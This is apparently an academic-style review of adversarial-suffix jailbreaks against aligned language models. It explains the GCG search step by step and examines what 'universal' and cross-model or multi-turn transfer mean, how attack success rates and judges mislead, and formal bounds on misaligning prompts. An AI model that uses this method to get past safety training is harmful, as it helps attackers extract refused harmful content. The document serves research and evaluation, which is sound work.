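# Transfer of adversarial suffixes across language models and conversations

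## What an adversarial suffix is and what "universal" covers

An adversarial suffix is a short string of text, found by an automated search, that makes a language model give an answer it would otherwise withhold. The attacker writes an ordinary request and adds the string to the end. The string mostly looks like a jumble of word fragments, stray punctuation and bits of code. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method behind most work on such strings.

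Researchers call an adversarial suffix universal if it works on many different requests. They usually show this on a single model at the start of a conversation. They need separate evidence to show whether the suffix still works on another model, or after several turns have changed the model's input.

### What a chat model reads

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens $x_{1:n}$, a model $M$ computes the probability $P_M(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$ that each token in the vocabulary comes next. It writes a reply by picking a token from that distribution, adding it to the sequence and repeating the process. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

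In a chatbot, software places the user's message inside a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's message and the model's reply begin and end. In the setting that Zou and colleagues attack, the user controls only the user's message. The suffix sits at the end of that message, close to the start of the reply.

A standard chat model has no memory of a conversation apart from its text. At every turn, the software gives the model the whole conversation again, including the system prompt and the model's own replies, and the model computes its next token from all of it. Serving software often stores intermediate results to save time, but the output still depends on the full sequence. Everything before the current user message is the history. A suffix in the fifth message therefore follows a long stretch of text that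 was absent when the attacker searched for the suffix.

After a model has learned from web text, developers train it further to refuse harmful requests. In the most common method, people compare pairs of replies, developers fit a reward model to those preferences, and reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. A cheaper method is to fine-tune the model on example conversations, some of which contain refusals. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, distinguish the two methods because the models they tested differed sharply in how well they withstood suffixes. Either method may make a compliant answer less probable without making it impossible. Zou and colleagues cite a conjecture by Wolf and colleagues (2023) that any training which weakens a behavior without removing it leaves the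 model open to adversarial prompts, and they consider their own results consistent with it.

### The search, step by step

GCG needs a number to minimize. Zou and colleagues use one that falls as the model becomes more likely to open its reply by agreeing and restating the request, such as "Sure, here is" followed by the thing asked for. They expect a model that starts this way to continue complying. A complete harmful answer would be a worse target, because many answers would serve the attacker equally well and any one of them fits only one request. The target includes the restatement because, with a bare "Sure", the search could settle on a suffix that cancels the request and asks for a joke, which the model would also answer with "Sure".

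Write $h$ for the history, $p$ for the user's prompt, $s$ for the suffix and $y_1, \dots, y_H$ for the tokens of the target opening. The loss for one prompt is

$$\ell_M(h,p,s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log P_M\left(y_i \mid h, p, s, y_{1:i-1}\right).$$

This is the cross-entropy loss. It is zero when the model is certain to open with the target, and it grows as the target becomes less likely: an opening with a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of about 6.9. (Zou and colleagues write all the earlier tokens as a single sequence. Splitting that sequence into $h$, $p$ and $s$ changes nothing in the mathematics and makes the history visible.)

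The suffix starts as placeholder tokens, twenty of them in the main experiments. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, testing every token at every position would take 640,000 runs of the model to find the best single swap, so GCG uses the model's gradients to make a shortlist. It represents each suffix token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a one at the token's place and zeros elsewhere. A single backward pass gives the slope of the loss along each entry of each vector, which roughly predicts how the loss would change if the attacker swapped in the corresponding token. For each position, GCG keeps the 256 tokens with the largest predicted drop in loss.

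The forecast is only rough because a slope describes very small moves, and exchanging one token for another is a jump. GCG therefore computes the true loss for a sample of the 5,120 possible swaps (20 positions with 256 tokens each). It samples 512 candidates, each a copy of the current suffix with one randomly chosen position changed to a random token from that position's shortlist. After computing the loss for all 512, it makes the greedy choice and keeps the candidate with the lowest loss as the new suffix. The algorithm as printed does not compare the new suffix with the old one, so the loss can go up from one step to the next. Over 500 steps, GCG computes the exact loss 256,000 times.

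Hardly any of this was new in 2023. HotFlip, a 2017 attack on text classifiers, already used one-hot gradients to choose swaps, and AutoPrompt (2020) added the exact check on a shortlist. AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG divides the same number of tests among all positions. When the goal was to make a model print a given harmful string exactly, this small change raised the success rate from AutoPrompt's 25% to 88% on Vicuna-7B (an open chat model trained partly on ChatGPT conversations) and from 3% to 57% on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat.

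For a suffix meant to serve many prompts $p_1, \dots, p_m$, each with its own target opening, the attacker minimizes the average

$$\bar{\ell}_M(h,s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell_M(h,p_j,s).$$

Zou and colleagues use the sum instead of the average, which doesn't change the minimum. They rescale each prompt's gradient to unit length before adding them, so that no one prompt dominates. They start with a single prompt and add the next only when the current suffix works on all the prompts so far. To make a suffix more likely to transfer, they also sum over several models, which is straightforward as long as the models share a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens). The history $h$ stays fixed throughout, although the formula could also average over histories.

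### Where the word comes from

"Universal" entered this literature from image recognition. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one faint pattern $v$ that changes a classifier's label when somebody adds it to almost any photograph. For a classifier $\hat{k}$ and a distribution of natural images $\mu$ they require

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\left[\hat{k}(x+v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\right] \ge 1-\delta.$$

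The first condition keeps the pattern faint, and the second sets the share of images the pattern must fool. "Universal" here meant most inputs from a named distribution, with $\delta$ as the allowed failure rate. Later uses of the word tend to drop both the "most" and the named distribution.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" computed its patterns from 10,000 training images and tested them on 50,000 others. For two of the six networks, the pattern changed the label of more than 93% of the unseen images. The paper also tested each network's pattern on the other five networks. It treated success there as an additional property and called patterns that passed both tests "doubly universal". The results across networks were good but clearly weaker. A pattern changed the label of 77.8% to 93.7% of images on its own network, and 39.2% to 74.0% on another network.

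Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to text in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. Their trigger is a fixed sequence of tokens that an attacker adds to any input from a dataset. Their search minimizes the expected loss over that dataset, an earlier form of the average above. A single word made one model label 99.43% of entailed sentence pairs as contradictions. They too treated transfer between models as a separate property, one that universal attacks "often" have.

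They also described universal attacks as context-independent. In their experiments, the context was a single input with no earlier turns: a film review, a pair of sentences, a question with its paragraph, or a short text for the language model GPT-2 to continue. The description was accurate for these tasks, but applying it to a chatbot halfway through a conversation would overstate what they showed.

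### Four claims under one word

Success depends on at least four things, and it helps to write them all down. Let $J$ be a judge, a person or a program that looks at a reply and returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. Then

$$A_J(M,h,p,s) = \Pr\left[J(R,p)=1\right], \qquad R \text{ a reply of } M \text{ to } (h,p,s),$$

is the chance that suffix $s$ succeeds on prompt $p$, in model $M$, after history $h$. The notation adapts one by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They define a system with its configuration, a prompt, a transformation of the prompt (adding a suffix, for instance) and a judge. In their version the system prompt belongs to the configuration and earlier turns have no symbol of their own.

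The four claims that often travel under the word "universal" differ in which argument of $A_J$ they change.

| Claim | Model $M$ | History $h$ | Prompt $p$ | Suffix $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works on one prompt | source | default | the prompt used in the search | a new search for each prompt |
| Works on many prompts | source | default | new prompts of the same kind | fixed |
| Works on other models | new | default | old or new | fixed |
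| Works under other histories | source | new | old or new | fixed |

"Default" stands for the usual system prompt and template with no earlier turns. "Source" is the model on which the attacker ran the search.

A one-prompt success rate can mislead because it measures how often the search succeeds more than how well any one suffix works. If GCG breaks 99 of 100 prompts one at a time, it produces 99 suffixes, each of which may work only on the prompt it was made for. Only the many-prompt claim is about a single suffix, and only that claim fits the definition of "universal" given by Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. and Wallace et al.

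*Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (Zhang and Wei, 2024) reports baselines for plain GCG that show how much success rates differ between these claims. The tests used short searches of 20 steps and 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, the benchmark built by Zou and colleagues. With a separate search for each prompt, GCG succeeded on 75.0% of the requests in Vicuna-7B. Suffixes optimized on 20 prompts and tried on all 100 averaged 38.1%. When Zhang and Wei took the best suffixes from such runs on Mistral-7B, another open model, and used them on Vicuna, the rate was 11.3%, compared with 3.0% with no attack. None of these tests measured whether a suffix still works when the conversation history changes.

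Meade and colleagues use "universal" in yet another way, to mean that a suffix works across models. Their title denies this kind of universality, since they tried suffixes across 13 open models and found transfer inconsistent. Yet they also report that most of the suffixes they optimized on models aligned by fine-tuning generalize to new unsafe instructions from several domains, which is universality in the 2016 sense. Someone who knows only the title could easily conclude the opposite. This finding doesn't conflict with the 2023 work of Zou and colleagues either. Meade and colleagues reproduced part of that work and say their results do not contradict it.

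The claim about other histories is not disputed in this way, mostly because these papers seldom make it explicit. It comes up once in Zou and colleagues' paper. Their suffixes rarely worked on Anthropic's Claude 2, and for one showcase example they first had the chatbot play a word game that set up substitutes for key terms in the request, then sent the attack. In the notation above, they changed $h$. The example shows that an earlier turn and a suffix can succeed together, but it doesn't show how much the suffix contributed or give a success rate.

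Even four arguments leave out some conditions, such as the string's position in the message. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) compares GCG strings optimized to go before the prompt with strings optimized to go after it, and also tests strings in both positions to separate the effect of position from the effect of the search. Sampling settings are also left out, and they raise the question of how to count a success.

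### Counting successes

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that even this definition makes the measure sound more uniform than it is. Most published rates count the goals, or requests, that the attacker got answered, and studies differ in how many tries they allow per goal. If one reply succeeds with probability $A$, at least one of $K$ independent replies succeeds with probability $1-(1-A)^K$, which is 98% when $A = 0.01$ and $K = 392$.

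In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, GCG scored 31% with one reply per prompt, while a rival method scored 89% using the best of 392 replies, so the two figures measure different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times per request, at a high randomness setting and with no attack, and found at least one "successful" reply for 83% of requests. That rate is partly due to the test set, in which many supposedly harmful questions were innocuous. The well-known 2023 transfer figures for commercial models need the same care, because in the highest of them a request counts as broken if any one of several suffixes works.

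A success rate is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Zhang and Wei's requests to Mistral succeeded 42.5% of the time without a suffix and 46.0% with one that came from Vicuna, so reporting only the 46% would greatly overstate the suffix's effect. Meade and colleagues report the difference between the rates with and without the suffix, and set negative values to zero.

The last component is the judge. The simplest one searches the reply for stock refusals such as "I'm sorry" and counts a success if it finds none. Zhang and Wei used this method and conceded that it is controversial. It will pass a reply that agrees and then turns into nonsense, or one that answers a different question. GCG adds a further problem because its search optimizes the opening of the reply. A judge that looks only for an agreeable opening measures nearly the same thing as the search's loss. It does not test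 whether a harmful answer follows, which requires reading the rest of the reply.

*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored GCG attacks both by matching refusal phrases and by having OpenAI's GPT-4o assess the replies. On AdvBench requests, phrase matching gave a success rate of 93.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, while GPT-4o gave 62.6%. For Llama-3.2-1B, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%. Phrase matching was unreliable on a much larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, because the model's written-out reasoning rarely contains the stock phrases even when it does not comply. GPT-4o rated only 4.0% of that model's replies as harmful. The paper is a company preprint, and GPT-4o can also misjudge replies, but the gaps of around 30 points on the two small models are larger than many of the differences that papers on transfer try to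 explain.

Judges that read the whole reply make mistakes too, and the mistakes need not be the same for every model. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of true successes that the judge recognizes and FPR the share of failures it wrongly passes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

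In their example, two systems are equally vulnerable, with $\alpha = 0.5$, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But it overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Transfer is hard to measure when $\alpha$ is low. If a suffix never works on the target model, the measured rate equals the FPR, so a judge that wrongly counts one failure in ten as a success will report 10% transfer when the true rate is zero. Nonsensical suffixes may make this worse, because they can confuse the model into giving rambling, made-up answers of a kind that has fooled common judges before.

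*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measures how bad the errors get by checking four automated judges against 6,642 human labels. The replies came from four open models under five kinds of attack, including GCG. People rated each reply from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful. They rated compliance, not accuracy, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. In this sample, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. On GCG replies from Llama-3.1-8B, one judge had an area under the ROC curve of 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

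These results look somewhat worse than they would in everyday use, because people labeled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. That removed most of the plain refusals, which any judge gets right. But flagged replies are the ones counted as successes in a reported ASR. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the raw rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that people confirm. In one comparison, this moved the attack with the highest raw rate to last place. The correction depends on the labels used to measure precision, so a figure measured on the source model's first replies may not hold for another model or for a reply ten turns into a conversation.

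## Why success on fixed prompts guarantees nothing about other models or conversations

Even a perfect judge can score only the replies a tester collects, and most tests of a suffix collect replies from one model at the start of a conversation. Basic statistics shows how far the results of such a test generalize.

### What a held-out test bounds

A universal suffix normally has to pass a test on held-out prompts, meaning prompts that the search did not use. Let $D$ be the distribution that the prompts come from. The true success rate of the suffix is

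$$a(M,h,s) = \mathbb{E}_{p\sim D}\left[A_J(M,h,p,s)\right],$$

and the test estimates it by $\hat a$, the share of $n$ prompts on which the attack succeeds. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, limits the error:

$$\Pr\left[\,|\hat a - a| \ge t\,\right] \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a margin of $t = \sqrt{\ln 40 / 2n}$, which is about 0.14 for 100 prompts. If a suffix succeeds on 88 of 100 held-out prompts, its true success rate is at least 0.74, with 95% confidence. Halving the margin requires four times as many prompts.

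The inequality holds for any model and any distribution of prompts, but it requires independent draws and a suffix fixed before the test. An attacker who tries ten suffixes on the same 100 prompts and reports the best one needs a margin of 0.17. People also assemble benchmarks by hand, and nobody knows how closely these resemble real attackers' requests.

The margin also leaves out the judge's mistakes, which a larger sample does not reduce. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of attacks that resample many variations of a prompt, included a human audit of replies from one small Qwen model that automated judges had counted as successes. People found real harm in only 14% of the replies counted by one judge and in 79% of those counted by another.

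The model $M$ and the history $h$ are constants in the formula for $a$, so the 88 successes are equally consistent with a suffix that works everywhere and one that works only on one model and in the first message. Testing more prompts of the same kind, however many, would not distinguish between these possibilities.

If a suffix is tested on inputs from a distribution $P$ and used on inputs from $Q$, the two success rates differ by at most the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, which is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of inputs. This bound is useful when the two distributions mostly produce the same inputs. But if every test input has no earlier turns and every input in use has five, the distributions share no inputs. The distance is then 1, the largest possible, so the bound allows any success rate in use from 0 to 1. The bound doesn't apply to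 a new model, because the same input then leads to different reply probabilities.

Success on the held-out test is still evidence that a suffix may transfer, because models often treat similar text similarly, and two models with similar training may share a weakness. But these are empirical claims that have to be tested separately.

### Three ways the conditions can change

A suffix that works on one model may fail on another, even if the second is only an updated version of the first. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that suffixes can transfer between models, but that success depends on the combination of model, prompt and suffix. *Snare* (2026) built a defense into several models using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Suffixes optimized on the base versions stopped working on the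 adapted ones.

The history can also change independently of the attack. For example, the operator may have written a longer system prompt, or the user may have spent ten turns on a recipe before pasting in the suffix. A tester can check this fairly easily by drawing pairs of a prompt and a history. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the distribution of pairs, with the same margin of 0.14 for 100 pairs. But the result is an average, so it can hide a group of histories under which the suffix always fails.

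A harder case is a history that the attack helped to write. Let $u_t$ be the user's message at turn $t$, including any suffix, and $r_t$ the model's reply. Then

$$h_{t+1} = (h_t, u_t, r_t), \qquad r_t \sim P_M(\,\cdot \mid h_t, u_t).$$

The model's reply depends on the user's message, which includes the suffix, so changing the suffix changes the distribution of conversation histories at the next turn. A tester therefore can't collect the histories first and then compare suffixes on them.

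Suppose a suffix in the second message succeeds with probability 0.8 if the model complied with the first message, and 0.1 if it refused. A tester collects ordinary conversations, in which the model complied with the first message 90% of the time, and measures a success rate of $0.9\times0.8 + 0.1\times0.1 = 0.73$. An attacker instead puts the suffix in both messages, and the model refuses the first one 70% of the time. The success rate for the second message is now $0.3\times0.8 + 0.7\times0.1 = 0.31$. It fell because the mix of conversation histories changed, while the model and the two conditional probabilities stayed the same.

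Robotics researchers studied this problem years before chatbots. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a program that learns to drive by copying an expert. Training assumes that inputs are independent draws from one distribution, but the program's own steering determines what it sees next. Suppose it errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert encounters. Over $T$ steps of its own driving, it can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes on average, because one mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went, where it keeps making them. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 20$, that is 4 mistakes, compared with 0.2 if the error rate stayed constant.

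Ross and colleagues also prove a better bound for a program that errs at rate $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches by itself. Its extra loss is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ bounds the later damage from a single mistake. The same reasoning suggests testing a suffix in the conversations it produces.

Errors earlier in a conversation can make a language model less accurate even on arithmetic. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, then sent one word per turn and asked for the running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, although its weights and the task were the same. Accuracy fell below its starting level even when the history had no errors, so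 length alone also reduced it. Larger models were no more resistant to errors in the history, but models that write out their reasoning before they answer were not affected by them.

Keeping a running total is very different from answering harmful requests, and the size of the effect varies by task even within arithmetic. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter that goes up by one each turn stays reliable where the running total fails. The arithmetic experiments establish that a model's own replies can change its later behavior, but they don't show in which direction a refusal or a compliant answer to a prompt with a suffix will change it.

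### One suffix for every history, or a suffix for each

Two statements about an attack are easy to confuse because they differ only in the order of "some" and "every". Fix a model $M$, a prompt $p$ and a success rate $\tau$ that the attacker would accept. The strong statement is that one suffix works under every history:

$$\exists s\;\forall h:\; A_J(M,h,p,s) \ge \tau.$$

The weak statement is that under every history some suffix works, possibly a different one each time:

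$$\forall h\;\exists s:\; A_J(M,h,p,s) \ge \tau.$$

The strong statement implies the weak one, but not the other way round. A counterexample needs only two histories and two suffixes, as in the invented success rates below.

| | Suffix $s_1$ | Suffix $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| History $h_1$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| History $h_2$ | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If these are the only options and $\tau = 0.8$, the weak statement is true and the strong one is false. An attacker who knows the history gets 0.9. An attacker who must choose a suffix without knowing the history can guarantee only 0.1 by always using the same one, or 0.5 by tossing a coin to choose.

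Suppose a tester runs the search under $h_1$, finds $s_1$, and tries it under $h_2$, where it succeeds one time in ten. This low rate applies only to $s_1$ and doesn't show that the intervening turns made the model safer, because $s_2$ works under $h_2$. To learn whether the model is safe under $h_2$, the tester has to search again under $h_2$, and even an unsuccessful search may have missed a suffix that works. Attacks that choose each message after seeing the last reply exploit this difference between one suffix failing and the model being safe.

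Some published results that sound like universal attacks are of the weaker kind. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, borrow the idea of a reachable set from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system with inputs. For a given starting text, the reachable set contains every output that some added prompt can produce. Using starting texts from Wikipedia, they searched for prompts of at most ten tokens that would make a chosen token the model's most likely continuation. On three models, they could reach the true next token at least 97% of the time, and the 75 tokens the model initially rated most likely at least 85% of the time. Prompts of four tokens or fewer moved a few tokens from the bottom of the model's ranking to the top.

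The search produced a separate prompt for each starting text and target, so the 97% supports the claim that some prompt works for each history, but the search didn't test whether a single prompt works for all of them. The result covers only one next token, which is much less than a harmful answer, and the prompt was added before the starting text, whereas a suffix comes after the history. Bhargava and colleagues treat their percentages as lower bounds because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists.

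Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) reach a broader conclusion by argument alone in *Taming AI Bots*. They model a chatbot as a dynamical system whose state is the text so far, and derive conditions under which suitable input can steer it to any meaningful state, given enough time and memory. This too is a claim that some input exists. They add that designers can change how the bot picks its next token to avoid undesirable states, which would make the deployed system harder to steer than the bare model.

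### An attack that must succeed five times

Some attacks need to succeed more than once. Suppose a static attack (one whose text the attacker fixes before the conversation) has to work at each of five turns, and works at any given turn in 90% of conversations. If the turns are independent, the chance of five successes is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. If they aren't, the chance can be anywhere from 50%, when a different tenth of conversations fails at each turn, to 90%, when the same tenth fails at every turn.

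Sinha and colleagues introduce their work with the formula $p^t$ and state that it assumes each step succeeds independently with the same probability $p$ and the model never corrects an error. Under these assumptions, the probability of success falls below one half after about $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ steps, which is between six and seven for $p = 0.9$. Their own experiments, however, show that step accuracy is not constant.

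The correct formula multiplies conditional probabilities. With $S_t$ for success at turn $t$,

$$\Pr[S_1,\dots,S_5] = \Pr[S_1]\,\Pr[S_2\mid S_1]\cdots\Pr[S_5\mid S_1,\dots,S_4].$$

Suppose the attack works at the first turn with probability 0.6, and each success raises the chance at the next turn to 0.95 because the model continues in the style of its earlier replies. The probability of five successes in a row is then $0.6\times0.95^4 \approx 0.49$. Someone who measured 0.6 in fresh conversations and assumed that turns were independent would predict $0.6^5 \approx 0.08$. If success instead makes the model more cautious, the same assumption gives an estimate that is too high.

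Averaging over prompts can also break independence between turns. Suppose half the prompts succeed every time and the other half succeed 80% of the time, with independent turns for each prompt. The average success rate is 90%, which would give a 59% chance of five successes in five turns if turns were independent overall, but the actual chance is about 66%.

Experiments on persistence often report a conditional success rate. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026), which studies suffixes that make a model follow a supplied passage, counts later turns only in conversations where the suffix worked on the first turn. This is a sensible way to measure how an effect wears off, but the chance of success on both the first turn and a later one is this conditional rate multiplied by the first-turn success rate.

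### Behavior Expectation Bounds

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) give the best-known formal result on adversarial prompts in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They use a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds to prove the conjecture mentioned earlier that weakening a behavior is not enough to protect a model.

The framework gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behavior, such as politeness. A model's behavior after a prompt $x$, written $B_{\mathbb P}(x)$, is the expected score of its next sentence. The main assumption is that the probability the model gives to any whole text is a mixture,

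$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+,$$

where $\mathbb{P}_-$ is an ill-behaved component with a small weight $\alpha > 0$ and $\mathbb{P}_+$ is a well-behaved one. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the true success rate of the previous section.) After every possible prompt, the ill-behaved component must have an expected score of at most some negative number $\gamma$. And the two components must remain distinguishable: when $\mathbb{P}_-$ generates text, each new sentence must on average be more probable under $\mathbb{P}_-$ than under $\mathbb{P}_+$, by more than $\beta$ on a logarithmic scale.

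Given these assumptions, for any $\epsilon > 0$ there is a prompt after which the model's expected score is below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and its length in sentences is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right).$$

The proof rests on Bayes' rule. After reading $x$, the model is again a mixture, but with a new weight $w$ on the ill-behaved component:

$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(x)}{\mathbb{P}_+(x)}.$$

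Text that is much more probable under $\mathbb{P}_-$ therefore shifts the model toward $\mathbb{P}_-$. The values $\alpha = 10^{-8}$ and $\beta = 6$ are in line with estimates that Wolf and colleagues made on Llama models. With these values, if each sentence multiplies the odds by $e^6 \approx 403$, the weight on the ill-behaved component is about 0.40 after three sentences and 0.996 after four. If $\alpha$ were a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need little more than one extra sentence.

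When a well-behaved system prompt comes first, the attack length guaranteed to work grows in proportion to the length of that prompt. Conversation adds another obstacle, because the model writes part of the text it later reads. Its early replies most likely come from $\mathbb{P}_+$, and a sentence such as "I will not say that" is more probable under $\mathbb{P}_+$, so it shifts the odds back toward $\mathbb{P}_+$. The model can therefore re-align itself through its own replies unless the user's misaligning messages are long enough.

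The theorem on conversations makes additional assumptions. It caps at $\beta'$ the average amount by which a sentence of a well-behaved reply can shift the odds, and at $\sigma^2$ the variance per sentence. For user messages $q_i$ and replies $a_i$ over $n$ turns, it guarantees misalignment with probability $1-\delta$ when the user's text has a total length of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\beta'}{\beta}|a_i| + \frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{n|a_i|}{\delta}}\right) + n.$$

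Wolf and colleagues estimate $\beta = 20$, $\beta' = 30$ and $\sigma^2 = 50$ for the behavior agreeableness on Llama-2-13B-Chat. If the model gives five replies of four sentences each and $\delta = 0.1$, outweighing the replies takes 30 sentences, the allowance for chance variation adds about 25, and the last term adds 5. The guarantee requires more than 60 sentences from the user, compared with a handful in a single prompt.

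Prompts of these lengths are sufficient, but Wolf and colleagues point out that shorter ones may work too, so the theorem doesn't prove that a model will withstand a user who writes less. The idea that the model re-aligns itself comes from the proof, which treats every reply as well-behaved. The same formula for the odds also favors the attacker once the ill-behaved component dominates, because the model's replies then mostly come from that component and strengthen it further.

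### What the bounds imply for a given suffix

The theorems imply almost nothing about any particular suffix. They prove that a misaligning prompt exists, and the conversation proof builds each user message to fit the replies before it. In the terms used above, this is "for every history some message", an adaptive attack. The theorems don't guarantee that a suffix the attacker fixed in advance will work.

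The framework does help to explain how such a suffix could fail. If we split the text into history, prompt and suffix and take logarithms, the formula for the odds becomes

$$\ln\frac{w}{1-w} = \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \ln\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(h)}{\mathbb{P}_+(h)} + \ln\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(p,s\mid h)}{\mathbb{P}_+(p,s\mid h)}.$$

With $\alpha = 10^{-8}$ the first term is −18.4. Suppose the prompt and suffix together contribute +20. With an empty history the total is 1.6, which gives the ill-behaved component a weight of 0.83. If the history contains a refusal that contributes −10, the total is −8.4 and the weight falls to about 0.0002, even though the last term is still +20. In a real model the history would probably change the last term as well, and on another model all three terms would be different.

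Nobody can determine these numbers for an actual suffix, because a real model's components are not accessible. Wolf and colleagues approximated them by fine-tuning a copy of Llama-2-13B-Chat to make statements of the undesired kind. They then gave sentences sampled from the copy to the original model. About three sentences were enough to misalign it, and a system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The experiment supports the proposed mechanism, but its prompts were readable statements in the style of the unwanted behavior. A GCG suffix does not resemble such statements, and it may work in a way that the mixture doesn't describe.

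The attack's success also depended on formatting. In the experiment that misaligned the model, the sentences were separated by the kind of markers used between chat turns. To estimate $\beta$, Wolf and colleagues trained the copy with plain separators instead, because the original model then resisted misalignment and could serve as $\mathbb{P}_+$. The estimates of $\beta$ therefore come from a different set-up than the successful attack.

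The mixture assumption is not restrictive by itself, since any distribution can be written as a sum of two others. The stronger assumption is that one component behaves badly after every prompt, including prompts that would lead almost any writer to be polite, and stays distinguishable from the other however long the text grows. Wolf and colleagues show that the main result still holds if the components slowly become harder to distinguish as the text grows, although the prompts then have to be longer. The scores also cover only the next sentence, while a harmful answer usually takes many, and a model can stop after one bad sentence.

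A later theorem does not assume a mixture, but it also focuses on whether a working prompt exists. *Mission Impossible* (2024) derives a lower bound on the probability that an attacker who can change a query only within a fixed limit can find a prompt that works for a given harmful concept. The bound rises with the attacker's freedom to change the query and with the number of harmful responses relative to safe ones. The attacker may still need a different prompt for each concept, and the result does not cover a string reused unchanged on another model or in a later turn.

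## Controlled experiments on transfer between prompts and between models

The theorems don't establish how often an existing suffix will keep working when the prompt or the model changes. Researchers have measured this directly since 2023. Their best-known results seem to conflict, largely because the groups attacked different models and defined success differently. In 2023, suffixes from small open models worked on several commercial chatbots. In 2024, similar suffixes failed on many open models, and in 2025 single suffixes again worked on a wide range of targets.

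### One suffix for many requests

Zou and colleagues optimized a single suffix on 25 harmful requests from AdvBench, then tested it on 100 others. They did this once for Vicuna-7B and once for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The Vicuna suffix worked on all 25 original requests and 98% of the new ones. The Llama suffix worked on 88% of the original requests and 84% of the new ones. AutoPrompt, an older search method, did equally well on Vicuna but worked on only 35% of the new requests on Llama.

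The small drop from old to new requests suggests that the suffixes did not depend on the wording of the 25 old requests, but the new requests were fairly similar to the old ones. Meade and colleagues note that AdvBench is repetitive, with 25 instructions that contain the word "bomb", so a random split leaves similar requests on both sides.

Each of these figures also comes from a single search. Meade and colleagues repeated the experiment with three suffixes per model and a judge that checks for refusal phrases. On Vicuna, the best suffix worked on 93.3% of new requests, and the average across the three was 75.8%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best reached 59.7% and the average was 38.0%, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. They attribute the difference from the original 84% to the random choice of the 25 requests. On this evidence, an attacker who runs the search once on Llama should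 expect a result closer to 38% than to 84%.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues ran a separate GCG search for each request on Llama-2-7B-Chat and succeeded on 56% of requests. A single suffix optimized on several requests together succeeded on 84% of requests outside its search. The two tests used different sets of requests, but a 28-point gap is hard to explain that way. A perfect search would do at least as well on its own request as any suffix made for others, because it could find that same suffix. GCG's searches must therefore often stop at poor solutions, and adding more requests somehow helps them find better ones.

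### Transfer to the commercial models of 2023

For the transfer tests, Zou and colleagues optimized each suffix on several models at once. They made two suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, using different random seeds, and a third on those two models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. Each search used 25 requests and ran for 500 steps, and they kept the suffix with the lowest loss from each. They tested the suffixes on 388 other requests.

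The suffixes worked nearly every time on several open models that were not used in the search. Some of these models were easy to break even without a suffix. Pythia-12B complied almost as reliably when the researchers just told it to start its answer with "Sure, here's". ChatGLM-6B, a model from a different family, was clearly harder to break.

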